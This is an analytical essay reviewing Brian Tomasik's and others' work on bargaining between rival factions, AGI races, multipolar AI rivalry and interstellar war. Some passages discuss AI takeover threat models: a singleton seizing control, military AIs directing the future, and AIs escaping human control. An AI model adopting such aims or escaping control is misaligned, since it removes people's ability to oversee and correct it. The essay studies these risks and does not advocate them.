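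Some agents would lose by settling. Tomasik described one that wants to build an enormous happy brain and believes that the brain's value grows with the square of its size. If *M* is all the matter within reach, a 50% chance of getting it all is worth *M*²/2 to this agent. A guaranteed half is worth (*M*/2)², or *M*²/4, so the agent prefers the gamble.

The brain builder would need about 71 per cent of the matter to give up an even chance of everything, because its value grows with the square of its share and 0.71² is about a half. A rival whose value grew in proportion to its share would want at least 50 per cent, so the two couldn't agree on a split. A rival with steeply diminishing returns might be easier to satisfy. If its value grew with the square root of its share, it would accept 25 per cent, and the remaining 75 per cent would be enough for the brain builder.

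Tomasik thought agents of this type were rare. His case for compromise depends heavily on that guess, because it concerns what advanced AI systems, or the people who control them, will want once they are far richer than anyone today.

### How power sets the shares

A faction with a 30 per cent chance of winning can expect 30 from a race, so it will reject any offer below 30. Each side's minimum therefore depends on its chance of winning, which Tomasik thought would roughly follow its money, political support, technology and potential for growth. He compared a growing movement to a start-up deciding whether to sell. Groupon refused 5.75 billion dollars from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012. Even so, he expected the movement against wild-animal suffering to grow and did not want it to settle early for too little.

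Tomasik admitted that such bargains amount to "might makes right" and saw no way to avoid this. Animals therefore have no share of their own, and neither do suffering subroutines, which are parts of a larger computation that might themselves be able to suffer. Both benefit only if someone with power cares about them. In another of his examples, a robotics company trains its robots with an effective but painful learning algorithm, and campaigners demand a ban. The legislature lets the company use the algorithm only when it can show an ethics committee a clear need. The robots suffer less because the campaigners had enough votes or influence to win a concession from the company.

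Persuasion can change each side's share of power, and Tomasik asked whether it does anything more than that. He thought honest argument does open-minded people a service, while smear tactics hurt one side as much as they help the other. He considered a farmer who believes that African Americans should be slaves and doesn't want anyone to change his mind. Tomasik accepted that persuading the farmer would harm him by his own standards, but pointed out that a compromise weighted by power would still be more than 99 per cent against slavery. This is reassuring only because opponents of slavery now have nearly all the power. The same rule would have protected slavery in a society that slaveholders dominated.

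Power sets the minimum for each side but doesn't settle how to divide the gain above it. For this Tomasik turned to the mathematician John Nash, whose bargaining solution picks the settlement with the largest product of the two sides' gains over fighting. Suppose the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning and the welfarists 20 per cent. With the same formula as before, some possible settlements are:

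| Welfarists get | Ecologists get | Welfarists' gain over 20 | Ecologists' gain over 80 | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 26 | 93.24 | 6 | 13.24 | 79.44 |
| 30 | 91 | 10 | 11 | 110 |
| 34 | 88.44 | 14 | 8.44 | 118.16 |
| 40 | 84 | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| 44.7 | 80 | 24.7 | 0 | 0 |

The product is largest when the welfarists get about 34 and the ecologists about 88. The welfarists, the weaker side, get a third of what they want with a fifth of the power, because the ecologists lose little by granting the welfarists' first demands. With even odds, the same method gives the welfarists about 61 and the ecologists about 63.

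Nash's rule is one reasonable way to choose a settlement, but the two sides don't have to use it. If each side states a demand, every settlement in the table is a Nash equilibrium. For example, once the ecologists insist on 84, the welfarists can only accept 40 or ruin the deal. The two sides could therefore each insist on a different row and end up racing, although both prefer every row between the extremes to a race. Tomasik noted that other bargaining solutions follow from different axioms. With more than two factions, some may leave the talks and make a separate deal, and he cited three competing proposals for dividing the gains among many parties.

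A side can also have leverage unrelated to its chance of winning. In Tomasik's example, a staple maker has half as much power as a paperclip maker and so might expect a third of the resources. But if it could design staples with paperclips inside them, it could demand more than a third in exchange for including the paperclips.

### Fearon's bargaining range

Racing has no cost in Tomasik's example, so the whole gain from compromise comes from how the two sides value their shares. The political scientist James Fearon had started from the costs of war, asking in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states fight when both would be better off agreeing to the likely outcome without fighting. Tomasik cited him as having made the same observation about settlements.

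Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 1, and A would win a war with probability *p*. War would inflict losses of *c*<sub>A</sub> on A and *c*<sub>B</sub> on B. A can expect *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> from fighting, so it prefers any settlement that gives it more. B can expect 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub>, so it prefers any settlement that gives A less than *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Both therefore prefer peace whenever A's share lies between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. With even odds and losses of 0.1 each, any settlement that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than war.

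Fearon needed three assumptions for this result. There must be some true probability that A would win, even if the states estimate it differently. Neither state can prefer a gamble to getting the gamble's average outcome for certain, which rules out agents like Tomasik's brain builder. The states must also be able to divide the territory as finely as they like.

Fearon measured the costs of war relative to what the winner gains. If the prize in a conflict over AGI is the whole future, even the costs of a terrible war may be small by comparison. At a relative cost of 0.001, the range of settlements both sides prefer to war shrinks to between 0.499 and 0.501, and a small misjudgement is enough to miss it. Fearon also showed that if both states dislike risk, such a range exists even when war has no costs. In a contest for the whole future, then, the case for compromise has to rest mainly on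 Tomasik's argument about diminishing returns.

A race can still leave both sides worse off if haste makes the AI dangerous. If the race in Tomasik's example carried a 20 per cent chance of a disaster that both sides valued at 0, each could expect only 40 from racing. A settlement worth 60 would then be a 50 per cent improvement instead of a 20 per cent one.

### Why rivals fight anyway

Tomasik considered the objection that if settlements are so attractive, they should be everywhere. His example was two evenly matched bull seals fighting over a harem of 100 cows, when they could take 50 each and avoid the injuries. He suggested that evolution might not have found this solution, perhaps because judging who would win is harder than fighting to find out. The animals might also disagree about the odds, or bluff. Or they might already settle most disputes by showing off their size, so that people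 notice only the disputes that end in fights.

Tomasik added a small model in a footnote. Two animals that fight over a prize worth 2 average −1 each, because an injury counts as −4, while two that share it get 1 each. An animal that fights strangers but shares with its own kind does better in a population of such animals than one that always fights or always gives way, so the behaviour is stable once it is common. This result depends on the animals being able to recognise each other, and an impostor that looked like a sharer and then attacked would make the behaviour unstable.

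Human campaigners also waste effort opposing each other. Tomasik quoted a 2008 proposal by the philosopher Toby Ord that charities for and against gun control should cancel some of their spending and give the money to a cause they both support. Tomasik had never heard of an organisation that arranged this. He thought each side might overestimate its own effectiveness or refuse to admit that its opponent achieves more per dollar. Donors might also give to show which side they are on, in which case cancelling the donation would defeat its purpose.

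Several of these answers rely on disagreement about the odds of victory. Fearon agreed that such disagreement could destroy the bargaining range. If both states in the example above were certain of victory, each would demand at least 0.9 of a territory worth 1. But he argued that disagreement alone can't explain war between rational states, because they could compare their information and correct their estimates. He argued that they fail to do this because they have private information about their strength and resolve, and a reason to lie about it.

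Verbal warnings are hard to believe because a weak state will say whatever a strong one would say. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect because German leaders had expected some "blustering" from St Petersburg. The German chancellor hid how firmly Germany supported Austria because he did not want his country to look like the aggressor, so Britain may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July. A state can make its warnings believable by mobilising troops, but mobilising itself risks war.

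Secrecy can also be too valuable to give up. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they would beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and a plan for a surprise attack. It might have gained concessions by convincing Russia of its strength, but explaining how it expected to win would have reduced its chances in a war.

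Tomasik was more hopeful about disagreements over facts. He thought rational agents would treat each other's opinions as evidence, so he expected conflicts of values to matter more in the long run. Yet he admitted to sometimes overstating his beliefs, for a reason that fits Fearon's account. Suppose Alice thinks there are 180 countries and Bob thinks there are 210, when the right answer is 195. If Bob moves to 195 and Alice refuses to move, their joint decision is the average, 187.5. If Bob sticks to 210, the average is 195, so he has a reason not to report his real opinion even though he and Alice want the same thing.

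Rivals who agree about everything can also fail to settle if neither can trust the other to keep the bargain. Fearon compared them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose that in the example above a state wins with probability 0.65 if it attacks first and 0.35 if the other does. Each state now needs a share of at least 0.55 to make a surprise attack unattractive, but the two shares can't add up to more than 1.

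This weakens one of Tomasik's arguments. He recommended that suffering reducers offer cooperation first and withdraw it from those who don't reciprocate, a strategy that did well in Robert Axelrod's tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Fearon pointed out that repetition doesn't help the gunslingers, because a dead man can't retaliate. Tomasik accepted that the race for the first AGI is a single game and placed his hopes in the many smaller steps before it. But if everyone knows that the last step makes retaliation impossible, a rival's good behaviour in the earlier steps is weak evidence of what it will do then.

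A shift in power creates a similar problem even without surprise attacks. For example, a rising state A and a declining state B might dispute something worth 1 each year, with each year worth 10 per cent less than the one before, so that the entire future is worth 10. B would win a war with probability 0.7 today but only 0.4 from next year, and each side would lose 1 by fighting. If B fights now, it can expect 7 − 1 = 6. If it waits, then even if A concedes everything this year, from next year A can push B down to what B would then get from fighting, which is 4 − 1 = 3, or 2.7 at today's value. Waiting is worth only 1 + 2.7 = 3.7 to B, so it attacks.

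A permanent 65 per cent share for B would have been better for both, giving B 6.5 instead of 6 and A 3.5 instead of the 2 it can expect from war. But A can't commit to respecting that share once it is stronger. Tomasik's start-up comparison leaves out this danger. A movement or country that postpones a settlement because it expects to grow gives its rivals a reason to act before it grows.

Fearon's last explanation is that some stakes are indivisible. France and Prussia, for example, could not divide the Spanish throne between their candidates. Fearon found this reason less convincing than the others, since states can usually pay compensation, link one dispute to another, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have done with construction contracts. Tomasik raised a related difficulty about sacred values. People often become less willing to compromise over a holy site when offered money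 for it, though they may give it up for a concession on something equally sacred.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that indivisible stakes are another problem of trust. Because fighting destroys resources, there is always some agreement that both sides prefer to war, even if the prize can't be divided or the two sides enjoy gambling. Two of Tomasik's brain builders could draw lots for the universe instead of fighting, if the loser could be relied on to accept the result. Powell also doubted that a lack of information explains war as well as many scholars think. Britain, for example, became readier to fight in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. Powell traced several kinds of failed bargaining to large, rapid shifts in power. An AGI race would threaten such a shift even if the rivals understood each other perfectly.

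Tomasik mentioned enforcement only briefly. He wrote that compromise requires robust ways of making and keeping agreements, which peaceful societies with courts have and a "wild west" of AI development would lack. He thought keeping a bargain would be especially hard if one faction already controlled the future and faced no opposition. He expected the race to end that way, so his proposal depends on solving the enforcement problem, which he left to others.

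### Disasters and the room for compromise

Tomasik began to treat compromise as a measure of how well the future might go in his February 2013 essay *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* He made major changes to it that November, and the Center on Long-Term Risk now hosts it online. Tomasik asked how a disaster such as a pandemic or nuclear war would affect politics if humanity survived, whereas people usually worry about the deaths it would cause or the chance that it might end humanity.

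Tomasik thought humanity would probably survive a nuclear war. In a 2008 survey on catastrophic risks, the median respondent put the chance of nuclear wars killing more than a billion people at 10 per cent, and the chance of their causing extinction at only 1 per cent. Tomasik expected the survivors' world to be poorer, more frightened and more prone to war. He thought war would lead governments to fund technology, take risks and distrust each other. They would race to build whatever AGI they could get to work first, which would make an agreement that respected many people's values less likely. He guessed that a future shaped by such a race might be 10, 100 or even 1,000 per cent worse than one shaped by slow and cautious development.

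Tomasik's evidence for the link between war and dangerous technology is fairly good. The Second World War produced the Manhattan Project, which employed more than 130,000 people. India's nuclear programme followed its conflict with China, and Pakistan's followed its defeat in 1971. He offered much less evidence that disasters cause wars. The survey figures measure how deadly people expected disasters to be, not how survivors would behave.

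Tomasik also considered how disasters might help. They might make people more sensitive to suffering, or slow technology down and leave more time for reflection. A shared danger might also unite enemies, as in the Robbers Cave study of 1954, in which two hostile groups of campers cooperated to solve a problem that affected them all. He found these ideas speculative and said that nobody should support catastrophes even if they were useful, because so many people care deeply about preventing them. He preferred working on cooperation directly, since the path from preventing a pandemic to a better AGI agreement is long and uncertain.

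In July 2015 Tomasik partly withdrew his conclusion. He had found it plausible that even a pure negative utilitarian, who cares only about reducing suffering, should want to prevent catastrophes. He now gave more weight to the chance that some of them, such as an engineered disease, would kill everyone. On that view, extinction would prevent a civilisation that might spread suffering through space. He therefore stopped supporting work to reduce existential risks other than those from AGI. He made an exception for AGI because an AI that killed humanity would probably settle space anyway. The summary at the top of the page still gives the older argument, with the retraction in a note below it.

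Few people outside this strict view would agree with him on this point. For anyone who also values human lives, the effect on compromise is one more reason to prevent disasters.

### The estimate of January 2014

Tomasik next tried to put a number on the value of promoting cooperation. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation* (2014) contains his Fermi estimate, a rough calculation that multiplies a series of guesses. Each guess assumes that the earlier conditions hold, and Tomasik meant them to be low:

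| Step | Guess |
|---|---|
| Humanity survives dangers other than AI for the next few centuries | 40% |
| It develops strong AI in that time | 20% |
| The AI adopts human values | 5% |
| Those values then last indefinitely | 5% |
| Without further effort, nations compete to build AI for their own ends | 10% |
| A huge campaign for cooperation would turn competition into compromise | 10% |
| One year of one person's work, as a share of that campaign | 1 in 10 billion |
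| Reduction in future suffering from compromise | 1 in 1,000 |
| The nations' AIs would otherwise have kept their different values | 10% |
| Discount because efforts may backfire | 0.3 |

The huge campaign would involve one in every hundred working adults, about 50 million people, for 200 years. Tomasik assumed that a smaller effort would have a proportionally smaller effect. The product of all ten guesses, 6 × 10⁻²¹, is his estimate of the fraction of future suffering that one person could prevent in a year.

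The reduction of 1 in 1,000 comes from a hypothetical case with two superpowers, one of which cares slightly more about suffering. If the more caring power controlled the future, there would be an amount *X* of suffering, and if its rival did, there would be 1.02*X*. If each is equally likely to win, the expected amount is 1.01*X*. Tomasik supposed that a compromise would reduce this to 1.009*X*, because the more caring power could concentrate on the suffering that is easiest to prevent. The compromise works like the one between the ecologists and the welfarists, but the gain is much smaller.

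He then estimated how much suffering is at stake. Bostrom had calculated that the local supercluster of galaxies could support 10³⁸ human lives at a time for 10¹⁰ years, or 10⁴⁸ years of experience. Tomasik assumed that 1 part in 100,000 of this would be suffering and that the chance of such a future was 10⁻⁸. He also multiplied by 10⁻¹⁰ because it seemed incredible that people alive now should be among the few who can influence so many lives. That leaves 10²⁵ years of suffering. Multiplying by 6 × 10⁻²¹ gives 60,000 years of suffering prevented per year of work. At a salary of $150,000, that is about 150 days of suffering prevented per dollar.

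The further factor of 10⁻¹⁰ is an anthropic discount, based on treating one's own place in history as evidence about how long history will be. Tomasik pointed out that a discount of 10⁻⁵ would make the result 6 billion suffering-years instead of 60,000. A discount of 10⁻¹⁵ would make it 0.6. On some anthropic views, the discount grows in proportion to the size of the future and completely cancels its extra importance. Tomasik knew of no way to settle the matter and called such considerations an "Achilles heel" of calculations about the far future.

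The last line of the table determines whether the answer is positive. Tomasik guessed that work for cooperation has a 65 per cent chance of helping and a 35 per cent chance of doing equal harm, for instance by upsetting a stable nuclear balance. The difference is 0.3. At 51 to 49, the result would fall from 60,000 to 4,000. At 50 to 50 it would be zero, and at 45 to 55 a year of work would cause 20,000 suffering-years. He gave no evidence for the 65 per cent figure, and he himself feared one way such work could backfire, which was that publicity might start an AI race.

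He called the result a lower bound because it covers only one of many possible futures and most of the benefit probably lies in the others. It is a lower bound only if cooperation helps in those other futures on balance. He counted the gain from blending two nations' values but left out the suffering that a war between them might cause and the careless AI that a race might produce, both of which would clearly raise the figure. Replacing his 1 in 1,000 with 10 per cent, his lowest guess for the harm of a race, would have given 6 million. Even that change would be crude, because he chose several of the other factors to fit a story about preserving national values.

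Tomasik did not want anyone to compare his result with the cost-effectiveness figures that charities publish. He described his settings as "noisy and arbitrary" and did not claim that cooperation was better than other causes. He also noted that if infinite computation were possible, the same method would make every second of work infinitely valuable. He used the exercise mainly to make his reasoning concrete and find gaps in it.

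Tomasik's stronger reasons for cooperation don't depend on the calculation. Stable international institutions could restrain small groups of rogue developers and give people more time to think before making irreversible choices. Laws to protect sentient software would also have a better chance in a peaceful society than in a lawless one. Above all, he thought, cooperation would leave later generations better able to deal with problems nobody can yet foresee.

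### Moral trade in recent work

The idea reappears in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from the research group Forethought. The paper describes trade between people with different moral views as the most likely route to a very good future, though only under the right conditions. In one example, most people want an ordinary utopia and a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. If the majority had the Milky Way and the minority had every other galaxy within reach, both would get nearly everything they want. Groups could also create "hybrid goods", such as a society whose members are both very happy and very wise.

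Forethought is more doubtful than Tomasik about diminishing returns. In a very rich future, people will soon satisfy their easy wishes, leaving the ones that keep growing with resources, such as owning more galaxies or creating more copies of oneself. If value rises in proportion to resources on both sides, and each side has its own exact idea of the best use for them, the two sides have little to trade. The timing of a bargain therefore matters, because people who would settle for a modest share today might want far more once they are rich.

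Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues that a deal can at most double what each of two such parties could get alone. If each owns a galaxy, the best possible deal lets each get full value from both. The same limit applies to Tomasik's ecologists and welfarists, since the race already offers each side 50 and neither can get more than 100.

Larger groups could gain far more by putting their resources into something that every member values a little. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy and care a thousand times as much about simulations of themselves as about a shared good, such as new civilisations full of flourishing people. Acting alone, each will make simulations. If they all switch to the shared good, each gets a million times as much of something worth a thousandth as much, a thousandfold gain. But each person would do better still by making simulations while the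 others switched. Forethought thinks taxation is the proven solution and has found it surprisingly hard to design voluntary contracts that would work, even with superintelligent help.

The larger gains therefore require many people to share power and some way to make them contribute. A race that leaves one government in control removes the trading partners, and a settlement between two superpowers would include many people only if the superpowers shared power with their own citizens. Forethought expects superintelligence to make unbreakable contracts possible, which would remove much of Fearon's problem of trust. But rivals in an AGI race would need to trust each other before they had superintelligence, while each still feared that the other would get it first.

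## Rivalry and war between AI-controlled powers

If nobody wins the race to AGI outright, several powers with advanced AI will have to coexist. Writers at FRI said little about this before 2019. The institute's overview for newcomers, *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), covers how fast AI might improve, whether it would care about people and whether machines could suffer. None of the first eight headings in the Center on Long-Term Risk's version is about conflict between AI systems. Tomasik wrote most of what exists, in passages of essays on other subjects.

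### Many systems, then probably one

Tomasik's longest treatment of the subject is in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, first written in May 2014 and last updated on 3 January 2019. For years he had pictured a single AI suddenly pulling far ahead of everyone else. Early in 2014 a friend persuaded him that limited computing power would slow such an AI down and give others time to catch up. He also took up AI researcher J. Storrs Hall's argument that an AI would have to outpace an economy of seven billion people to conquer the world by improving itself, so it would do better to specialise and sell its services like everyone else.

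Even a country with a clear lead might not use it to destroy its rivals. The United States alone had nuclear weapons for several years after 1945 and did not destroy the Soviet Union. But Tomasik thought AI would permit much better surveillance than anyone had in the 1940s, so a monopoly on superintelligence might last without a war.

If AI improved slowly, Tomasik expected many systems of similar ability to hold each other in check "at least for a while". In the long run he expected a singleton, because a ruler whose servants are computers can reprogram them to want to obey and so doesn't have to worry about rebellion as a human king does. He also thought competition was unstable. Sooner or later one faction would conquer the others or they would all reach a lasting agreement, and competition would not return. But he allowed that an agreement might break down if the factions still disagreed.

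This is a better reason to think a singleton would last than to think one would form. Reprogrammed servants would protect each of several rivals from rebellion just as well as they would protect a single ruler, so a balance of power might also last a long time.

Tomasik illustrated both routes to a singleton with invented histories. In one, most of which he said he expected to be wrong, armies build many AIs of similar ability so that the AIs can restrain one another. The United States and China go to war in 2085, at first only with robots. The robots then start attacking people to make the other side give in. China has defences against nuclear missiles and threatens to annihilate the United States if it launches any, and the Americans concede after a few days. Other countries submit to China. By 2125 its AIs are expanding into space, with no concern for the animals and robots that suffer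 in their simulations and workforce. The war is short, but it does lasting harm by putting military AIs in charge of the future.

In the other history, digital assistants that have learned their owners' goals run most of the world by 2110, and some of them are in conflict. In 2130 the countries they lead form a world government to avoid destructive wars. They can trust each other because digital society is transparent, which makes promises easier to believe and enforce. Tomasik did not explain why rivals would let each other inspect their software, and without such inspection the agreement would face the problems of secrecy and trust that Fearon described.

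He gave conflict between AIs little weight when he set priorities. The essay scores possible projects out of 10 by their value to people who want to reduce suffering. Promoting a singleton over a multipolar world gets 1, although he thought it would lower the risk of "conflicts that cause cosmic damage". He wrote that helping the leading project might make arms races worse, and that it was far too early to tell who would lead. He gave 10 both to research on whether human-controlled or uncontrolled AI would cause more suffering and to designing AIs that would spread less suffering if they escaped control.

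War is also missing from the essay's made-up figures for future suffering. The entries for an uncontrolled AI cover painful subroutines, laboratory experiments, strange projects and attempts to enlarge the universe, and they add up to −210 in arbitrary units. Those for an AI with human-inspired values include sadists and simulations of nature, and add up to about −228. In 2014, then, Tomasik saw conflict mainly as something that would decide which values won, and did not count war itself as a large source of suffering.

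### Battles in simulation

*Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011) describes how rivalry could cause vast suffering that nobody wants. Tomasik did not date this passage and kept revising the essay until July 2019. The passage mentions the computer game *Total War: Rome II*, which came out in September 2013, so he probably wrote it no earlier than that, and possibly after 2018.

The game plans its moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many possible continuations of each move, records how often each move leads to a good outcome, and spends more time on the moves that look best. Tomasik thought rival AIs might plan real wars with a much improved version of this method, or something better. A planner that tested a million strategies a thousand times each would simulate a billion battles, possibly without fighting a real one. Soldiers in a computer game are too simple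 to worry about, but a planner facing a real enemy would need accurate forecasts, and soldiers simulated in enough detail to behave like real ones might also feel fear and pain.

Several assumptions have to hold for this to happen on a large scale:

| Assumption | Support for it |
|---|---|
| Rivals of similar strength last long enough to plan against each other | A guess, and Tomasik expected a singleton in the end |
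| Running huge numbers of simulated battles is worth the computing power | Game programs already plan this way |
| Useful forecasts require detail down to individual minds | Unknown |
| Software minds can be sentient | A disputed philosophical view |
| The simulated fighters suffer | A guess about how future fighters will work |
| The planners don't care enough to leave the suffering out | A guess about motives, made more plausible by competition |

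Tomasik argued in his 2014 essay that simulating a physical process exactly seems to take more matter and energy than the process itself. A computer smaller than a planet could not reproduce everything that happens on one, so even a superintelligence would have to simplify, and save the detail for whatever mattered most to the result. A general who only needs casualty rates can leave out the soldiers' minds. But if the fighters or their commanders are themselves software, a planner that obtained a copy could run it exactly, with no more computing power than the original uses. The mechanism is therefore most plausible for wars between digital minds.

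Those minds might not feel pain. In the same essay, Tomasik suggested that an AI could switch off its robots' pain and fear in battle. An accurate simulation of a robot that feels nothing would contain no suffering. But he thought intelligent robots might still be distressed at failing in their task.

Competition makes the last assumption more plausible, because a power that simplified its simulated soldiers out of compassion might plan less well than its enemy. Rivals could agree to leave suffering out of their simulations, but they could not easily inspect each other's computers. The simulations could also make war less likely, since two sides with excellent forecasts would disagree less about who would win and might settle instead. But because of the simulations, a secure peace could contain more suffering than a war between powers that planned badly.

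### Negotiating across a supercluster

Distance would make any settlement harder to reach and to enforce. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik imagined a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, a collection of galaxies about 110 million light-years across that includes the Milky Way. Digital delegates travelling as radio signals from the most distant galaxies would need 55 million years to get there, and the congress's decisions would take as long to get back. One round of talks would therefore take 110 million years, which would seem like 110 billion to digital minds that thought a thousand times faster than people.

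Tomasik assumed that the galaxies would have 10¹² years before the expansion of the universe pulled them too far apart. He divided this by roughly 10⁸ years per round to get about 10,000 rounds of talks (using 110 million years gives about 9,100). The delay is settled physics unless someone finds a way to send messages faster than light, but the number of rounds is much less certain. He acknowledged ignoring the growth in distances during the talks. If contact lasted only 10¹¹ years, there would be time for about 900 rounds at most. Sending new delegates before the old ones returned would allow more rounds, but the new ones would set out with less recent information.

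He also doubted whether a signal could travel so far. According to a table he cited, a 22-terawatt signal is detectable from 720 light-years away, so he suggested relay stations on stars or probes along the route. Distance is less of an obstacle than he thought, because range grows with the square root of power. Reaching 55 million light-years would take about 6 billion times as much power, which is only about 0.03 per cent of the sun's output. A civilisation spread over a supercluster could presumably supply that.

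Verification is a harder problem. Tomasik considered sending inspectors from every faction back to each home galaxy, but asked what would stop the faction there from destroying them. That faction might have to prove at the next session that it had left the inspectors alone, but he doubted that anyone could check the proof. The problem is one of game theory, because a faction that gains by cheating can expect no punishment for tens of millions of years, if ever.

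Tomasik preferred to have every faction represented in every galaxy, in proportion to its overall strength, so that rivals could watch each other at close range. This would work until one faction wiped out the others in some galaxy. Factions elsewhere in the supercluster might not find out, and might not be able to send a police force if they did.

Tomasik's main advice was for the factions to reach an agreement before launching the first self-replicating probes. They could divide the universe into regions, or they could agree on one mixture of their values for every probe to carry. If all the probes carried the same mixture, no faction would gain by seizing more than its share. Both plans require AIs to keep their goals for billions of years while they learn and change. He thought this would be very difficult, and that AIs in galaxies out of contact might develop different values and eventually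 fight, though nobody knows enough about such minds to do more than guess.

Bargaining would be easier within one galaxy than between galaxies. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so a round of talks would take 100,000 years, and 10¹² years would allow 10 million rounds. Because the Milky Way has 100 to 400 billion stars, Tomasik thought compromise could matter on a cosmic scale without any trade between galaxies.

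To reach a settlement before the first launches, the factions would have to agree early, perhaps while the race for AGI was still going on or had only just ended. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists races to grab resources beyond Earth among the problems that could arrive in quick succession once AI packs a century of technological progress into a few years. On that timetable, the factions would have very little time to negotiate.

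### Torres's argument for staying on Earth

Phil Torres, a philosopher outside FRI who now publishes as Émile Torres, argued in the journal *Futures* in 2018 that settling space would probably lead to endless conflict. In a popular version, *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018), Torres concluded that space settlement could make human annihilation more likely. People usually expect it to reduce that risk, because a disaster on one planet would spare the others. Torres credited the political scientist Daniel Deudney, author of the then-forthcoming book *Dark Skies*, with inspiring the article.

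Torres started from Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people without a government fight for resources, out of fear of each other, and to gain a reputation that deters attackers. Hobbes's solution was a Leviathan, a ruler with a monopoly on force. According to John Danaher's *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018), Torres then argued that peace in space would also require a Leviathan, but nobody could establish one, so people who settle space cannot rule out a catastrophic war.

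Torres thought a cosmic Leviathan was impossible for three reasons. Settlers would evolve or redesign themselves into new species, with different emotions and ways of thinking, and would come to distrust each other. The distances between colonies would prevent common institutions and cause misunderstandings. And future weapons might be so destructive that threats of retaliation would no longer keep the peace. Torres's examples include redirected asteroids, "sun guns" and particle colliders that make black holes. One colony might decide to end all suffering by killing everything that can suffer.

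On Earth, states mostly keep the peace without a world government, and some scholars credit democracy or trade for this. Torres replies that nothing guarantees that space colonies will be democratic or have anything to trade. The article recommends choosing the policy with the least bad worst case, and by that rule humanity should delay settling space for as long as possible.

Tomasik also thought settling space would probably increase suffering, but he advised people who shared this worry to bargain with supporters of settlement instead of trying to stop it. Those worried about suffering could accept settlement in return for safeguards, such as a promise not to spread wild animals or run painful simulations. He doubted that anyone could prevent settlement without extreme measures, and he did not want people trying to reduce suffering to become a hated group.

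Danaher pointed out that Torres sometimes seems to claim that war is likely and sometimes only that nobody can rule it out. The weaker claim is easier to defend but gives much less reason to stay on Earth. He also thought distance would make war less likely, since isolated colonies, unlike people crowded together on Earth, don't compete for the same resources and have little reason to care about neighbours 200 light-years away.

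### Ćirković's reply

The astronomer Milan Ćirković wrote the most detailed answer, and both Torres and Tomasik commented on his draft. Ćirković (2018), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, objected that Torres treated all kinds of settlement alike. Messages take minutes or hours within the solar system. They take years or decades between neighbouring stars, which Ćirković compared to the delays in ancient empires. The delays reach thousands or millions of years only across the galaxy and beyond, so Torres's worries about distance hardly apply to a colony on Mars.

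Ćirković was also right that a weapon able to destroy a galaxy, which Torres had mentioned, is close to fantasy. Pulling all the stars of the Milky Way apart would take about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, the energy released by converting more than 3,000 suns entirely into energy. Even then the stars would take tens of millions of years to separate, giving the enemy time to prepare. But Torres's argument doesn't need such weapons. Breaking up a planet like the Earth would take about as much energy as the sun emits in a week, and killing the people on it would take far less.

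Ćirković's claim that future minds will be peaceful is weaker. He argued that aggression is a product of natural selection, which advanced civilisations will leave behind. But the states in Fearon's account go to war without any aggressive instinct, because they can't trust each other or have reasons to hide what they know. Ćirković also relied on selection elsewhere in the same paper, to dismiss the fear that space would fill with AIs pursuing pointless goals, such as making paperclips. He argued that an AI devoted to building spaceships would beat them and spread its own values instead. If that kind of competition continues, some of the behaviour it rewards may continue too.

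Ćirković's sharpest objection was that Torres's argument also applies to life on Earth. Torres blamed diversity for war, but people who stay on Earth may also redesign their bodies and minds, and their enemies could reach them much more easily. Preventing war by preventing diversity would therefore require a repressive government on Earth as well. Ćirković added that if other intelligent species exist and are as warlike as Torres feared, a humanity confined to one planet would be an easy target.

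### Attack and defence between the stars

Ćirković thought defenders would have an overwhelming advantage in any interstellar war, unless one side had far better technology. Defenders know their own system, have supplies nearby and can concentrate their forces, while an invader has to bring everything across light-years. Defenders who are losing can also destroy whatever the invader came for. Unclaimed stars would be easier to take, and at least a billion would still be free even if settlers had taken 99 per cent of the Milky Way's stars. A colony also wouldn't need to invade anyone to spread its ideology, since broadcasting would take far fewer resources.

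Even if conquest looks unattractive for these reasons, a colony might still attack out of fear, Hobbes's second motive. It could destroy a dangerous neighbour without landing troops or capturing anything intact. Suppose it launches a projectile at 99 per cent of the speed of light towards a planet 10 light-years away. Light from the launch arrives after 10 years and the projectile after 10.1, so the defenders have about 37 days' warning. Each kilogram hits with the energy of roughly 130 megatons of TNT. Accelerating one tonne to that speed takes nearly as much energy as humanity now uses in a year, but a power that captured a billionth of the sun's output could collect it in under half an hour.

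These figures follow from well-established physics, although nobody knows whether anyone could build such a weapon, aim it at a planet years in advance and protect it from dust on the way. If it worked, Danaher's point about distant neighbours would be much weaker. A colony would have reason to care about anyone within range, and slow communication would make it harder to find out what they intended.

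Fast projectiles still would not guarantee a successful first strike. A planet follows a predictable orbit, but thousands of small habitats scattered through a solar system could move or hide, and the survivors could retaliate. Nuclear powers rely on submarines for the same reason. An attacker would have to be confident of destroying nearly everything at once, including any colonies its victim had around other stars. Whether an attack was worthwhile would therefore depend on how widely each power had spread and how well it could hide its weapons, and neither Torres nor Ćirković had any way to estimate those things.

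## How the term s-risk was introduced in 2016 and 2017

Torres wanted people to stay on Earth because settling space might lead to war. Tomasik had worried since 2011 that settling space would multiply suffering even without war. FRI turned his worry into a named category of risk, then had to explain how it differed from existential risk and why anyone should make it a priority.

### Tomasik's estimate of 70 per cent

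In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik estimated about a 70 per cent chance that settling space would cause more suffering than it reduced. He kept revising the essay, but the estimate is older than FRI, because he had given the same figure in a forum post by March 2013.
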